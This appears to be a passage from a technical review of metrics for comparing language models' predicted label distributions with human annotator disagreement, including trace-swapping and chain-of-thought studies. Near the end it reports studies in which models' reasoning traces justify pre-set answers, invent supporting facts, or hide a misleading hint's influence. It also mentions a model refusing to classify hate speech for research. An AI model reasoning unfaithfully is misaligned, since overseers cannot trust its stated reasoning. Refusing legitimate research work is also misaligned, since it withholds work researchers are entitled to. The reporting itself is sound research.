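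Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. If a label never appears in ten sampled runs, its estimated probability is zero, and the score becomes infinite if even one annotator chose it. Researchers who use repeated sampling must therefore smooth the counts or choose a bounded measure.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is bounded. It compares each distribution with their average, $a = (h+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(h,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)}$$

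The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced the ChaosNLI data, used the distance as its main measure because it is symmetric and bounded, while KL divergence is neither. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

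Other measures simply add up the gaps between the two distributions. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives a soft version of the Brier score and the Manhattan distance:

$$\text{soft Brier} = \sum_k (q_k - h_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Manhattan} = \sum_k |q_k - h_k|$$

The Manhattan distance, averaged over items, is the mean absolute distance between the model's distribution and the annotators'. Half the Manhattan distance is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose a "soft accuracy", $\sum_k \min(h_k, q_k)$, which is the share of the human distribution that the model gets right and equals one minus the total variation distance. Of the measures they tested, their soft metric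 agreed best with people's preferences between predictions, though the correlation was modest.

None of these formulas accounts for the order of the labels. If everyone chooses "not harmful", a model certain of "borderline" has the same Manhattan distance as one certain of "harmful". The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so it is twice as large for the model certain of "harmful". *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in predicting annotator disagreement whose organisers dropped cross-entropy, citing its counterintuitive properties. They used the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance for the other datasets.

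### One contested item, two predictions

Of 100 annotators who label another comment under the council story, 55 call it "not harmful", 35 "borderline" and 10 "harmful". Prediction A gives these labels probabilities of (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) and might come from a direct prompt. Prediction B gives them (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) and might come from the label tokens after a single reasoning trace.

| Measure | Target | A | B | Better |
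|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hard label | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Log loss | Hard label | 0.69 | 0.04 | B |
| Brier score | Hard label | 0.395 | 0.003 | B |
| Cross-entropy | Soft label | 0.94 | 1.71 | A |
| Soft Brier score | Soft label | 0.005 | 0.279 | A |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Soft label | 0.07 | 0.43 | A |
| Manhattan distance | Soft label | 0.10 | 0.82 | A |

The ranking reverses because cross-entropy on the soft label averages log loss over all the annotators, whereas log loss on the hard label counts only those in the majority. B's log loss is 0.65 lower than A's for each of the 55 people who chose "not harmful", but 2.46 higher for each of the 35 who chose "borderline" and 2.71 higher for each of the 10 who chose "harmful". Weighted by each group's share of the annotators, these differences are −0.36, +0.86 and +0.27, so B's cross-entropy is 0.77 higher than A's.

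The reversal happens because the "correct" label is a majority vote, not because the score uses a logarithm. If one randomly chosen annotator supplied the label for each item, the expected log loss would equal the soft cross-entropy, and A would score better on average over items like this one. Scoring against labels from one annotator per item can therefore penalise overconfidence that scoring against majority votes rewards.

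A soft score also does not show what is wrong with a prediction. Suppose a model gives the comment (0.10, 0.35, 0.55). This prediction has as much spread as the annotators' labels, but on the wrong labels. Its Manhattan distance is 0.90 and its cross-entropy is 1.69, close to B's 0.82 and 1.71. To find out whether a prompt makes a model's predictions too concentrated, a researcher also needs to compare their entropy with that of the annotators' labels, or at least compare the top probabilities.

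The direction of the KL divergence also affects the score. B's divergence is 0.78 when the terms are weighted by the annotators' shares, as above, but 0.44 when they are weighted by the model's probabilities, because errors on the labels B neglects then count for less. Singh and colleagues write that a prediction collapsed onto one label minimises this reversed version. This is wrong, because both versions reach their minimum of zero only when the two distributions match exactly, but the reversed version does penalise B less.

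### Clear and contested items

Concentrating probability on one label does not always worsen the score against the soft label. B scores better than A on both measures when the comment is near-unanimous. On the contested comment, B does worse than A on both if its 0.96 falls on "borderline".

| Annotators | Prediction | Log loss, hard label | Cross-entropy, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | A: 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
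| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | B: 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | A: 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | B: 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.71 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | B on the wrong label: 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 3.51 | 2.40 |

B has the lower cross-entropy once about 79% of annotators choose the top label, assuming the others still split 35 to 10.

The mix of items in a test set can therefore determine which prompt looks best. Suppose one prompt always yields A and another always yields B, which is more concentrated, and the test set contains only the two kinds of comment in the table. If 80% of the comments are near-unanimous, the average soft cross-entropy is 0.76 for A and 0.47 for B, so B looks better. If only 20% are, it is 0.89 for A and 1.40 for B. B scores better when more than about 58% of the comments are near-unanimous, and A scores better below that. Under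 log loss on the hard label, B scores better at any mix.

Real prompts give different items different distributions, and this moves the threshold a lot. Suppose the less concentrated prompt yields (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) on near-unanimous comments and A only on contested ones. Its cross-entropy on the clear comments is then 0.19, almost as good as B's 0.16, and the concentrated prompt scores better overall only if more than about 96% of comments are clear. Being equally certain on every item worsens a model's score on contested items, but being certain only where people agree worsens it very little.

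The number of annotators also affects the comparison. If only five people label the contested comment, their split will usually differ from 55–35–10 by chance. A model that predicted the true split exactly would still be an average Manhattan distance of 0.47 from theirs. Sampling noise therefore limits the soft scores that even a perfect model can achieve on average. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) estimates a comparable limit by dividing the human annotators into two groups and comparing their labels. For fine-grained labels, the total variation distance between the human groups averaged 0.45. An ensemble of models was 0.49 from the humans, close to the distance between the human groups. Individual models were 0.57 to 0.59 away, and a randomised baseline was 0.75 away.

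### Four prompts on 50 Frisian statements

*Decoding Sentiment with Large Language Models* (Oberhuber, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, compared prompts using both a single correct label and the spread of human labels. The texts were 50 statements about local energy policy by residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, translated from Frisian into English. Five annotators rated each statement on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Oberhuber gave Llama 3 direct and chain-of-thought prompts, each with either no examples (zero-shot) or the labelled training statements as examples (few-shot).

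In the hard-label condition, the model gave one category. In the soft-label condition, it stated a distribution, which Oberhuber scored by its cosine similarity to the annotators' split:

$$\frac{\sum_k h_k q_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}}$$

| Prompt | Accuracy, hard label | F1, hard label | Cosine similarity, soft label | F1, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 0.143 | 0.162 | 0.514 | 0.430 |
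| Few-shot, direct | 0.286 | 0.324 | 0.646 | 0.529 |
| Zero-shot, chain-of-thought | 0.357 | 0.352 | 0.596 | 0.476 |
| Few-shot, chain-of-thought | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.702 | 0.593 |

Few-shot chain-of-thought performed best on every measure. Zero-shot chain-of-thought ranked second and few-shot direct third on the hard label, and their order reversed on the soft label. In a third, "subjective" condition, the model had to predict each annotator's own label from that person's earlier ones, so Oberhuber tested only the few-shot prompts. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy from 21% to 40%, beating direct prompting for four annotators and tying with it for the fifth.

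The two middle prompts swap places, which is the kind of reversal the worked example predicts, but the sample is far too small to establish it. Oberhuber held out 30% of the statements for testing, and every hard-label accuracy is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 test items. If so, the two middle prompts differ by one statement on the hard label, with five right against four. The best prompt got seven right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 23% to 77%. Even its lead over the zero-shot direct prompt, which got two right, is inconclusive. If the best prompt got the same two right and five more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

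The labels are also noisy, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 between annotators, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two categories tied, Oberhuber used the one that came first as the hard label. "Slightly positive" was the hard label for 22 of the 50 statements. A model that always gave that answer would have been right 44% of the time on the full set, which is more often than three of the four prompts were right on the test items.

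The two columns of the table are on different scales, which weakens Oberhuber's conclusion that the model does better with soft labels than with hard ones. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure, and prediction B in the worked example gets 0.85. Guessing 0.2 for each of the five categories would score 0.62 when the annotators split 3–2 and 0.67 when they split 3–1–1, so the soft scores in the table, from 0.51 to 0.70, may be little better than guessing.

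The few-shot chain-of-thought condition may also not have tested reasoning before an answer. The instructions told the model to explain before answering, but the worked examples in the prompt gave the answer before the reasoning. If the model followed the examples' order, its reasoning came too late to affect the label.

### Larger comparisons

Ni and colleagues scored each stated distribution both ways, on a much larger scale. Their five datasets cover hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot answers, each reduced to two labels. The models stated what share of annotators would choose the positive label. The researchers scored the majority label with F1 and the distribution with the absolute gap between the stated and true shares, which equals the total variation distance when there are two labels. Each dataset had 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on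 which a third to a half of the annotators chose the minority label. The table shows results for prompts without examples, averaged over the five datasets and five model sizes.

| Setting | F1, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct prompt | 0.524 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Chat models, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.538 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
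| Reasoning-trained models | 0.537 | 0.228 | 0.246 |

For chat models, the chain-of-thought prompt was better in all three columns, so on average the hard and soft labels did not conflict. They did conflict on two datasets, in the opposite direction from the worked example. On the chatbot preferences, reasoning lowered F1 from 0.718 to 0.677 but improved the distance slightly, from 0.254 to 0.250. The "ambiguous emotion" task had a similar pattern. However, these models were predicting other people's answers, so the results do not show how reasoning changes the probabilities of the label tokens.

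On random items, reasoning-trained models came closest to the annotators, but on contested items they fell behind chat models given a chain-of-thought prompt. Across 50 matched comparisons with chat models, including prompts with examples, the reasoning-trained models were closer to the annotators in 62% of cases on random items and only 18% on contested ones.

A test set of only contested items favors predictions near 0.5. In Ni and colleagues' contested sets, the true share always lies between a third and two-thirds, so always answering 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.17. That would beat all three averages in the last column while ignoring the text. Testing on both random and contested items is more informative than testing on either alone.

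The better method of reading the model's answer also depended on the measure. In 120 matched comparisons on random items, distributions stated by the model were closer to the annotators' labels than repeated sampling in 92.5% of cases, but had the better F1 in only 28.3%. The prompts' wording may explain part of the gap, because the sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label rather than a share.

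Reasoning can also make a stated distribution too lopsided. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* compares chain-of-thought with standard prompts for predicting how groups of people answer surveys. Reasoning helped the small model OLMo-2-7B fairly consistently, but it helped Claude 3.5 only in some settings. When asked how much men say they know about science, Claude wrote that men tend to report more confidence than women, then gave a distribution more skewed than the real one.

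Predicting a broader distribution need not lower accuracy on the hard label. On ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues' classifiers were both more accurate (55.3% against 51.8%) and closer to the annotators after training on the full split of labels. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues trained models to detect an author's stance on controversial topics. Models trained on soft labels had higher F1 scores and lower confidence than those trained on majority labels. Both studies changed the training rather than the prompt, so they don't show that a prompt can broaden the distribution without lowering accuracy.

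Similar reversals occur when researchers choose between judge models. In one comparison in *Beyond correlation* (2024), a GPT judge matched the human majority better than Claude Sonnet did on every correlation measure, but not on a Jensen–Shannon measure that compares the spread of ratings. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that any two measures will rank some judges in opposite orders for some sets of human ratings, unless one measure always rises when the other does.

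They also tested which measure is better for choosing a useful judge, using five commercial models that rated online comments for toxicity. They considered a judge useful if its decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched those implied by the human ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on agreement with the majority label. It also ranked first on KL divergence in one direction, but Mistral Small ranked first in the other.

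Which choice was better depended on how the researchers interpreted the human answers. Raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" might also have accepted "toxic". If none of them would have, Sonnet's decisions matched the human ones on 61% of comments and Mistral Small's on 6%. If 30% of them would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. The reliability of a soft score therefore depends on the human distribution it uses, and forcing each rater to pick a single answer can distort that distribution.

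## What the reasoning text decides and what the model decides

When a model reasons before answering, its label probabilities may depend on the reasoning text, on the model's own tendencies, or on both. These influences are hard to separate in normal use because the same model writes the text and reads it. Chen, Hu and colleagues separated them by giving each model reasoning text that other models had written.

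### Swapping traces between models

They used seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters: Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Olmo-3-32B-Think, GLM-Z1-32B, Seed-OSS-36B, gpt-oss-20b, R1-Llama, and R1-Qwen. The last two were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

The test items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements per item. In two of its three parts, SNLI and MNLI, annotators read a context and decided whether a statement about it was true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). For example, one context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement says the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. In the third part, αNLI, annotators chose which of two hypotheses better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

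The SNLI and MNLI items are unusually contested because *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* selected only those on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. After 100 new judgements per item, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The αNLI part is a complete development set, so it also contains many items on which people agree.

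Each of the seven models answered every item once without reasoning, once with its own reasoning trace, and once with each of the other six models' traces. The researchers forced an answer by closing the reasoning block, then read the logits of the option letters. They measured accuracy, the Jensen–Shannon distance to the annotators' split, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the labels.

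Accuracy depended almost entirely on which model wrote the reasoning trace. On MNLI, all seven models scored 64.4% with Qwen's traces, 60.9% with Olmo's and 67.2% with gpt-oss-20b's. gpt-oss-20b itself scored 43.7% without reasoning and 68.5% with R1-Llama's traces. The Jensen–Shannon results depended more on which model was given the trace. R1-Qwen's stayed between 0.070 and 0.075 with every set of traces, and Seed-OSS's between 0.080 and 0.084.

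To put numbers on this, the researchers ran an analysis of variance on the 49 combinations of reader and trace source. It models the average score $y_{ij}$ of reader $i$ with traces from source $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the reader, $\beta_j$ the effect of the traces, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ whatever the two effects leave unexplained. Each part's share is its sum of squares divided by the total. The table gives the shares for complete traces.

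| Measure | Explained by | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Trace | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | Reader | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | Trace | 8.7% | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon | Reader | 83.3% | 67.7% | 76.9% |
| Rank correlation | Trace | 13.1% | 3.3% | 99.4% |
| Rank correlation | Reader | 71.1% | 81.7% | 0.1% |

Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text determines the top label, while the model reading it divides the remaining probability among the other labels according to its prior tendencies.

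These percentages describe variation between averages, and some of that variation is tiny. On MNLI, the reader has a larger effect than the trace source, but mean Jensen–Shannon values range only from 0.073 to 0.083 across readers and from 0.078 to 0.081 across trace sources.

The "trace" share also includes the influence of the model that wrote the trace. In ordinary use, the same model writes the trace and chooses the label, so its tendencies still affect the top label through the trace.

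The αNLI results do not fit the researchers' interpretation well. With only two options, all the probability not given to the top option goes to the other one. The reader's 76.9% must therefore reflect a difference in how much probability each model concentrates on the top option.

### The verdict at the end of the trace

To find out when the trace starts to explain more of the variation than the reader does, the researchers cut each trace at ten points, at sentence ends where possible, and repeated the analysis. By construction, the reader accounts for all the variation when there is no trace.

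| Part of trace read | Trace's share of accuracy, MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | Trace's share of Jensen–Shannon, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 4.2% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 30.6% | 67.3% | 6.1% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 76.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 83.5% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 8.7% |

On SNLI, more than half of the trace's influence on accuracy appears in the last tenth of the text. On MNLI, the influence starts to rise around 70% of the way through the text, and on αNLI it rises fairly steadily.

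Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the late rise to the way traces end. A trace usually closes with an explicit verdict, such as a statement that A must be the correct choice, which gives a reader a clear signal about the top label. It rarely includes information about how plausible the other options are. The researchers support this explanation with a few excerpts, which they call anecdotal, and they did not test what happens when the verdict is missing.

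Other experiments suggest that the verdict is only part of the explanation. *The Last Word Often Wins* gave models correct arithmetic followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion) in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. Most of the models in the trace-swapping study are about as large as Qwen2.5-32B, so they may not copy a verdict regardless of the reasoning before it. However, the reasoning in a trace about a parachutist normally supports its verdict, and the model reading it has no arithmetic to check the verdict against.

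Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, removed the stated answers from traces before passing them between five reasoning models. On medical calculations, sharing a trace still raised the models' agreement from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. So the body of a trace can also influence other models' answers, though 66% agreement is well short of the near-identical accuracies that complete traces produced on ChaosNLI. The tasks are too different to say how much of that gap comes from removing the stated answers.

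### Why the distance to human labels fell

In the published results, reasoning usually moved a model closer to the annotators. If reasoning concentrates probability on one label, it should usually do the opposite on contested items. The Jensen–Shannon value fell in 19 of 21 comparisons between a model's direct answer and its answer after its own trace. The two exceptions were Seed-OSS on MNLI and SNLI. For Qwen on MNLI, the value fell from 0.093 to 0.080 after reasoning, even though accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%.

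The likely reason is the way the study turns logits into probabilities. Instead of applying softmax, it divides each option's logit $s_j$ by the sum of the options' logits:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

For logits of 20, 17 and 15, this linear method gives 0.385, 0.327 and 0.288. Softmax at temperature 1 gives the model's actual relative probabilities for the three letters, which are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The linear method therefore makes an almost certain choice look almost undecided.

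The linear result also changes when the same number is subtracted from every logit, even though this has no effect on the model's output. Subtracting 14 leaves logits of 6, 3 and 1, which the linear method turns into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Softmax still gives 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, because the differences between the logits have not changed.

The linear method can create differences between models that are absent from their softmax probabilities. Suppose one model gives two options logits of 20 and 17, and another gives them 40 and 37. Softmax gives the first option 0.953 in both cases, but the linear method gives it 0.541 for the first model and 0.519 for the second. The reader accounts for a large share of the Jensen–Shannon variation, and part of that share could come from such differences in overall logit size.

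The published values suggest that the models' distributions were close to flat before reasoning. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* reports that the average Jensen–Shannon distance between an even split across the labels and the human labels is 0.302 on MNLI, 0.383 on SNLI and 0.321 on αNLI. Squared, these distances are 0.091, 0.147 and 0.103. The seven models' values before reasoning were similar, ranging from 0.077 to 0.095 on MNLI, from 0.124 to 0.145 on SNLI and from 0.094 to 0.112 on αNLI.

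The squares are the right comparison if the study reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the distance. Its main text calls the measure a divergence, but its appendix gives the formula for the distance. If the MNLI values were distances, they would be almost as low as the 0.070 between two separate groups of 100 people, which is hard to believe for models that disagree with the majority on a third of the items.

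If a distribution starts nearly flat, a slight tilt towards the annotators' most common label brings it closer to theirs, even if the model's ordinary probabilities have moved much further away. For example, annotators might split 55–35–10 on an item while reasoning changes a model's logits from 18, 17.5 and 16.5 to 20, 17 and 15.

| Method | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Distance before | Distance after |
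|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.346, 0.337, 0.317 | 0.385, 0.327, 0.288 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.356, 0.338, 0.306 | 0.426, 0.316, 0.258 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.547, 0.332, 0.122 | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The last two columns give Jensen–Shannon distances, computed with base-2 logarithms. The ordinary probabilities start almost equal to the human split and end far from it, but the linear method shows an improvement.

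*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by the same research group, had already shown that a low distance can mean very little. It tested the linear method and softmax, with a default temperature of 20, on 341 MNLI items. An even split across the labels had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.364 from the annotators, better than the 0.433 of the model Mixtral with the linear method. The researchers pointed out that an even split still provides no useful information for training, and added a measure that compares the pattern of labels across the whole dataset, on which an even split scores zero.

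### The softmax check

Chen, Hu and colleagues defend the linear method by arguing that softmax rescales the scores exponentially and can change their entropy, while simple division preserves it. This argument is weak because raw logits are not a probability distribution and so have no entropy to preserve. Also, adding the same amount to every logit changes the entropy of the linear version.

Their practical defence is better. Dividing by the sum fails if some logits are negative, but in this study the option letters' logits were always positive and typically above 10. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), also from this group, used the linear method for Llama 3 but switched to softmax for GPT-4o and Mixtral because some of their logits were negative.

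The researchers also repeated the step-by-step analysis of variance on MNLI using softmax. With complete traces, the reader explained 77.1% of the variation in Jensen–Shannon values and the trace 13.3%, close to the 83.3% and 8.7% from the linear method. Differences in overall logit size are therefore unlikely to have caused the result, since softmax ignores them.

The check used a softmax with a temperature of 10, although the main text calls it a standard softmax. At that temperature, a label whose logit is 3 higher than another's is only 1.35 times as likely, compared with 20 times at temperature 1. The distributions in the check were therefore still much flatter than the model's own. The check also covered only the analysis of variance on MNLI, not on SNLI or αNLI, and the researchers did not report whether the distance to human labels still fell after reasoning.

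The accuracy and rank-correlation results are more reliable, because neither method changes the order of the labels when all logits are positive. The trace determines the top label, and on MNLI and SNLI the order of the remaining labels depends mostly on the reader. But after reasoning, those labels may share only a few per cent of the ordinary probability, so their order may matter little in practice.

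The study leaves open whether reasoning moves these models' ordinary probabilities towards the annotators' or away from them, and how much of the distance depends on the trace. The result may differ from the worked example, because direct answers can also be very concentrated. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that most models' yes-or-no token probabilities were clustered near 0 or 1, unlike human ratings. If a model starts out nearly certain of an unpopular label, reasoning that leads it to the popular one will reduce the distance even at temperature 1. This could well happen on SNLI and αNLI, where all seven models became more accurate, but it is less likely on MNLI, where five of the seven became less accurate. Chen, Hu and colleagues have published their logits, so anyone could calculate this without rerunning the models.

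### Guiding an answer or justifying one

A reasoning trace can lead every reader to the same label even if the model that wrote it would have chosen that label without reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens on multiple-choice questions about commonsense, reading comprehension, logic and graduate-level science. They recorded each model's answer before reasoning, then used a softmax over the options to track the probability of its final answer after every step.

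Reasoning changed the answer in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models given a chain-of-thought prompt, and in 24% for the reasoning-trained models Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. On most tasks, the instruction-tuned models' confidence barely changed during the trace, which suggests that the reasoning mostly justified an answer the models already had. Qwen3-32B often showed the same pattern. QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when the model ended on its original answer.

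Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases, and their confidence often jumped near the end of the trace. But they may rely on reasoning less than the 65% suggests. On the five-option CommonsenseQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 19% of the time before reasoning, about the rate expected from guessing, and 86% afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the same model family, was right 87% of the time with no reasoning. The distilled model may have had the knowledge but been unable to use it when forced to answer at once. If so, its starting probabilities are a poor measure of its real uncertainty.

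If the model has settled on an answer before the trace begins, most of the concentration is already there. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned models' starting entropy was 0.14 on a scale where 1 is an even split, which is about the entropy of a distribution with 0.96 on one option and 0.01 on each of the other four. Reasoning can narrow that only slightly, and switching to a direct prompt would restore little spread. Repeated sampling would not help much either, because most traces would end on the same label.

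If the reasoning trace guides the answer, the model is less certain before it writes the trace, and the trace narrows its distribution over labels. A direct prompt or an average over many traces may therefore preserve some of the spread that a single trace removes.

Whether the reasoning text determines the answer seems to depend on the question as well as the model. *Reasoning Theater* found that on easier questions, researchers could read the final answer from a model's internal activity early in the trace, well before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the answer developed in the internal activity and the text together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that answers with and without reasoning matched mainly when the model held a strong initial belief.

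An intervention gives more direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), linear probes predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that activity along the direction the probes had found, the model changed its answer. In some of the resulting traces, the model invented facts to support the new answer, and in others it reached conclusions that did not follow from its own premises.

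These studies mostly used questions with one official answer, so they do not show how often traces influence judgements on contested labels. In the ChaosNLI results, reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MNLI from 43.7% to 67.2%, so it must have changed the top label on at least 23% of the items. Olmo's accuracy moved by only half a percentage point, which could mean that few labels changed or that many changes cancelled out.

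Reading the trace does not reliably distinguish the two cases. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading hint to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. Some distilled models never acknowledged the hint in their traces, yet their confidence in the suggested answer rose as the trace went on. The reasoning-trained models' confidence in the suggested answer started high and stayed high, even when they credited the hint in the trace.

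## Predicting how far human annotators disagree

The models in Chen and colleagues' trace-swapping study chose labels themselves. A model can also predict how people will disagree about a text, in which case it reasons about the annotators as well as the text. A moderation team could use these predictions to decide which comments need several human readers. Early studies of reasoning and subjective labels tested the narrower question of whether reasoning helps a model match one agreed set of labels.

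### Early tests on emotion and morality

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had six models, ranging from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4o mini, label short texts for emotions and for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Some prompts contained up to 45 labelled examples, and others up to 15 examples with reasoning written by an expert. On 100 test texts per task, the reasoning did not improve the moral labels, and it clearly improved the emotion labels only for the smallest model.

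To find out why, the researchers shuffled the examples so that texts, reasoning and labels no longer belonged together. The larger models' normal predictions were closer to their predictions from these shuffled prompts than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues concluded that larger models have "reasoning priors", meaning that examples barely change how they reason about a task. On the morality task, experts judged 99% of GPT-4o's explanations reasonable with proper examples and 81% with shuffled ones.

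The study scored models against one aggregated set of labels per text, so a model that matched a minority view lost points. The follow-up, *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024), compared the models with individual annotators. With examples but no reasoning, models tended to do better on the labels of annotators who differed more from the aggregate. Results with reasoning were mixed. Aggregation was only part of the problem, because a small classifier built on BERT, an older language model, still beat all six models, with and without reasoning.

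Reasoning also seems to change such judgements little in more recent models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with reasoning on and off. Agreement between the models' moral verdicts was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 21 scenarios that divided the models, reasoning raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, which the researchers call suggestive. These figures measure agreement between models, so they do not show whether reasoning brings a model closer to the spread of human opinion.

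### Sixty ways to ask for the split

Ni and colleagues, whose study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, asked models to predict how human annotators' labels would split. They tested five chat models, Tülu 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion), Llama-3.3 (70 billion) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). They used Tülu because Meta's own 8-billion-parameter chat model refused to classify hate speech. Each chat model was paired with a reasoning-trained model. DeepSeek-V3 was paired with DeepSeek-R1, and the other four with smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces.

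The hate-speech items came from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts. The three emotion tasks asked whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and the preference task asked which of two chatbot answers people found more helpful. Every item had at least four annotators. On contested items, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority.

Each prompt contained the original annotation guidelines and instructions to assess how much annotators would disagree and to consider how cultural, social and linguistic context might affect their reading. The researchers combined three reasoning settings (direct, chain-of-thought and reasoning-trained) with five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and stated or sampled answers, for a total of 60 set-ups.

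### Variance correlation

For a yes-or-no label, let $p_d$ be the share of annotators who answer yes on item $d$, and $\hat p_d$ the model's forecast of that share. The variance of the human answers is $p_d(1-p_d)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the human variance and the variance that the forecast implies:

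$$\text{VarCorr} = \mathrm{corr}\big(p_d(1-p_d),\; \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\big)$$

Distance measures how far off the forecasts are, while variance correlation measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the true shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.33 are each off by only 0.07, but they make the wrong item look more contested. Forecasts of 0.15 and 0.40 have a larger average error, 0.09, but put the items in the right order.

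Variance correlation cannot replace distance because it does not capture the overall level of the forecasts or the direction of an error. If the true shares are 0.40 and 0.50, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.20 give a perfect variance correlation, even though both are 0.30 too low. A forecast of 0.80 implies the same variance as a true share of 0.20.

Variance changes little near an even split. It is 0.25 for a 50–50 split, 0.24 for 60–40 and 0.09 for 90–10, so the measure mainly tests whether a model can separate near-unanimous items from the rest. Ni and colleagues therefore did not compute it on the contested items, where the human variance is between 0.22 and 0.25.

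As with distance, small groups of annotators limit the score that even a perfect forecaster can get. If 20% of people would call a post hateful, four random annotators will all agree about 41% of the time.

### Where reasoning helped

The table shows how often the first method in each row beat the second. The first, second and fourth rows use stated shares.

| Comparison | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, contested items |
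|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models: chain-of-thought against direct prompt | 64% | 72% | 70% |
| Reasoning-trained models against chat models | 40% | 62% | 18% |
| Stated shares against sampled answers | 95% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning-trained models: extended twice against normal length | 60% | 72.5% | 57.5% |

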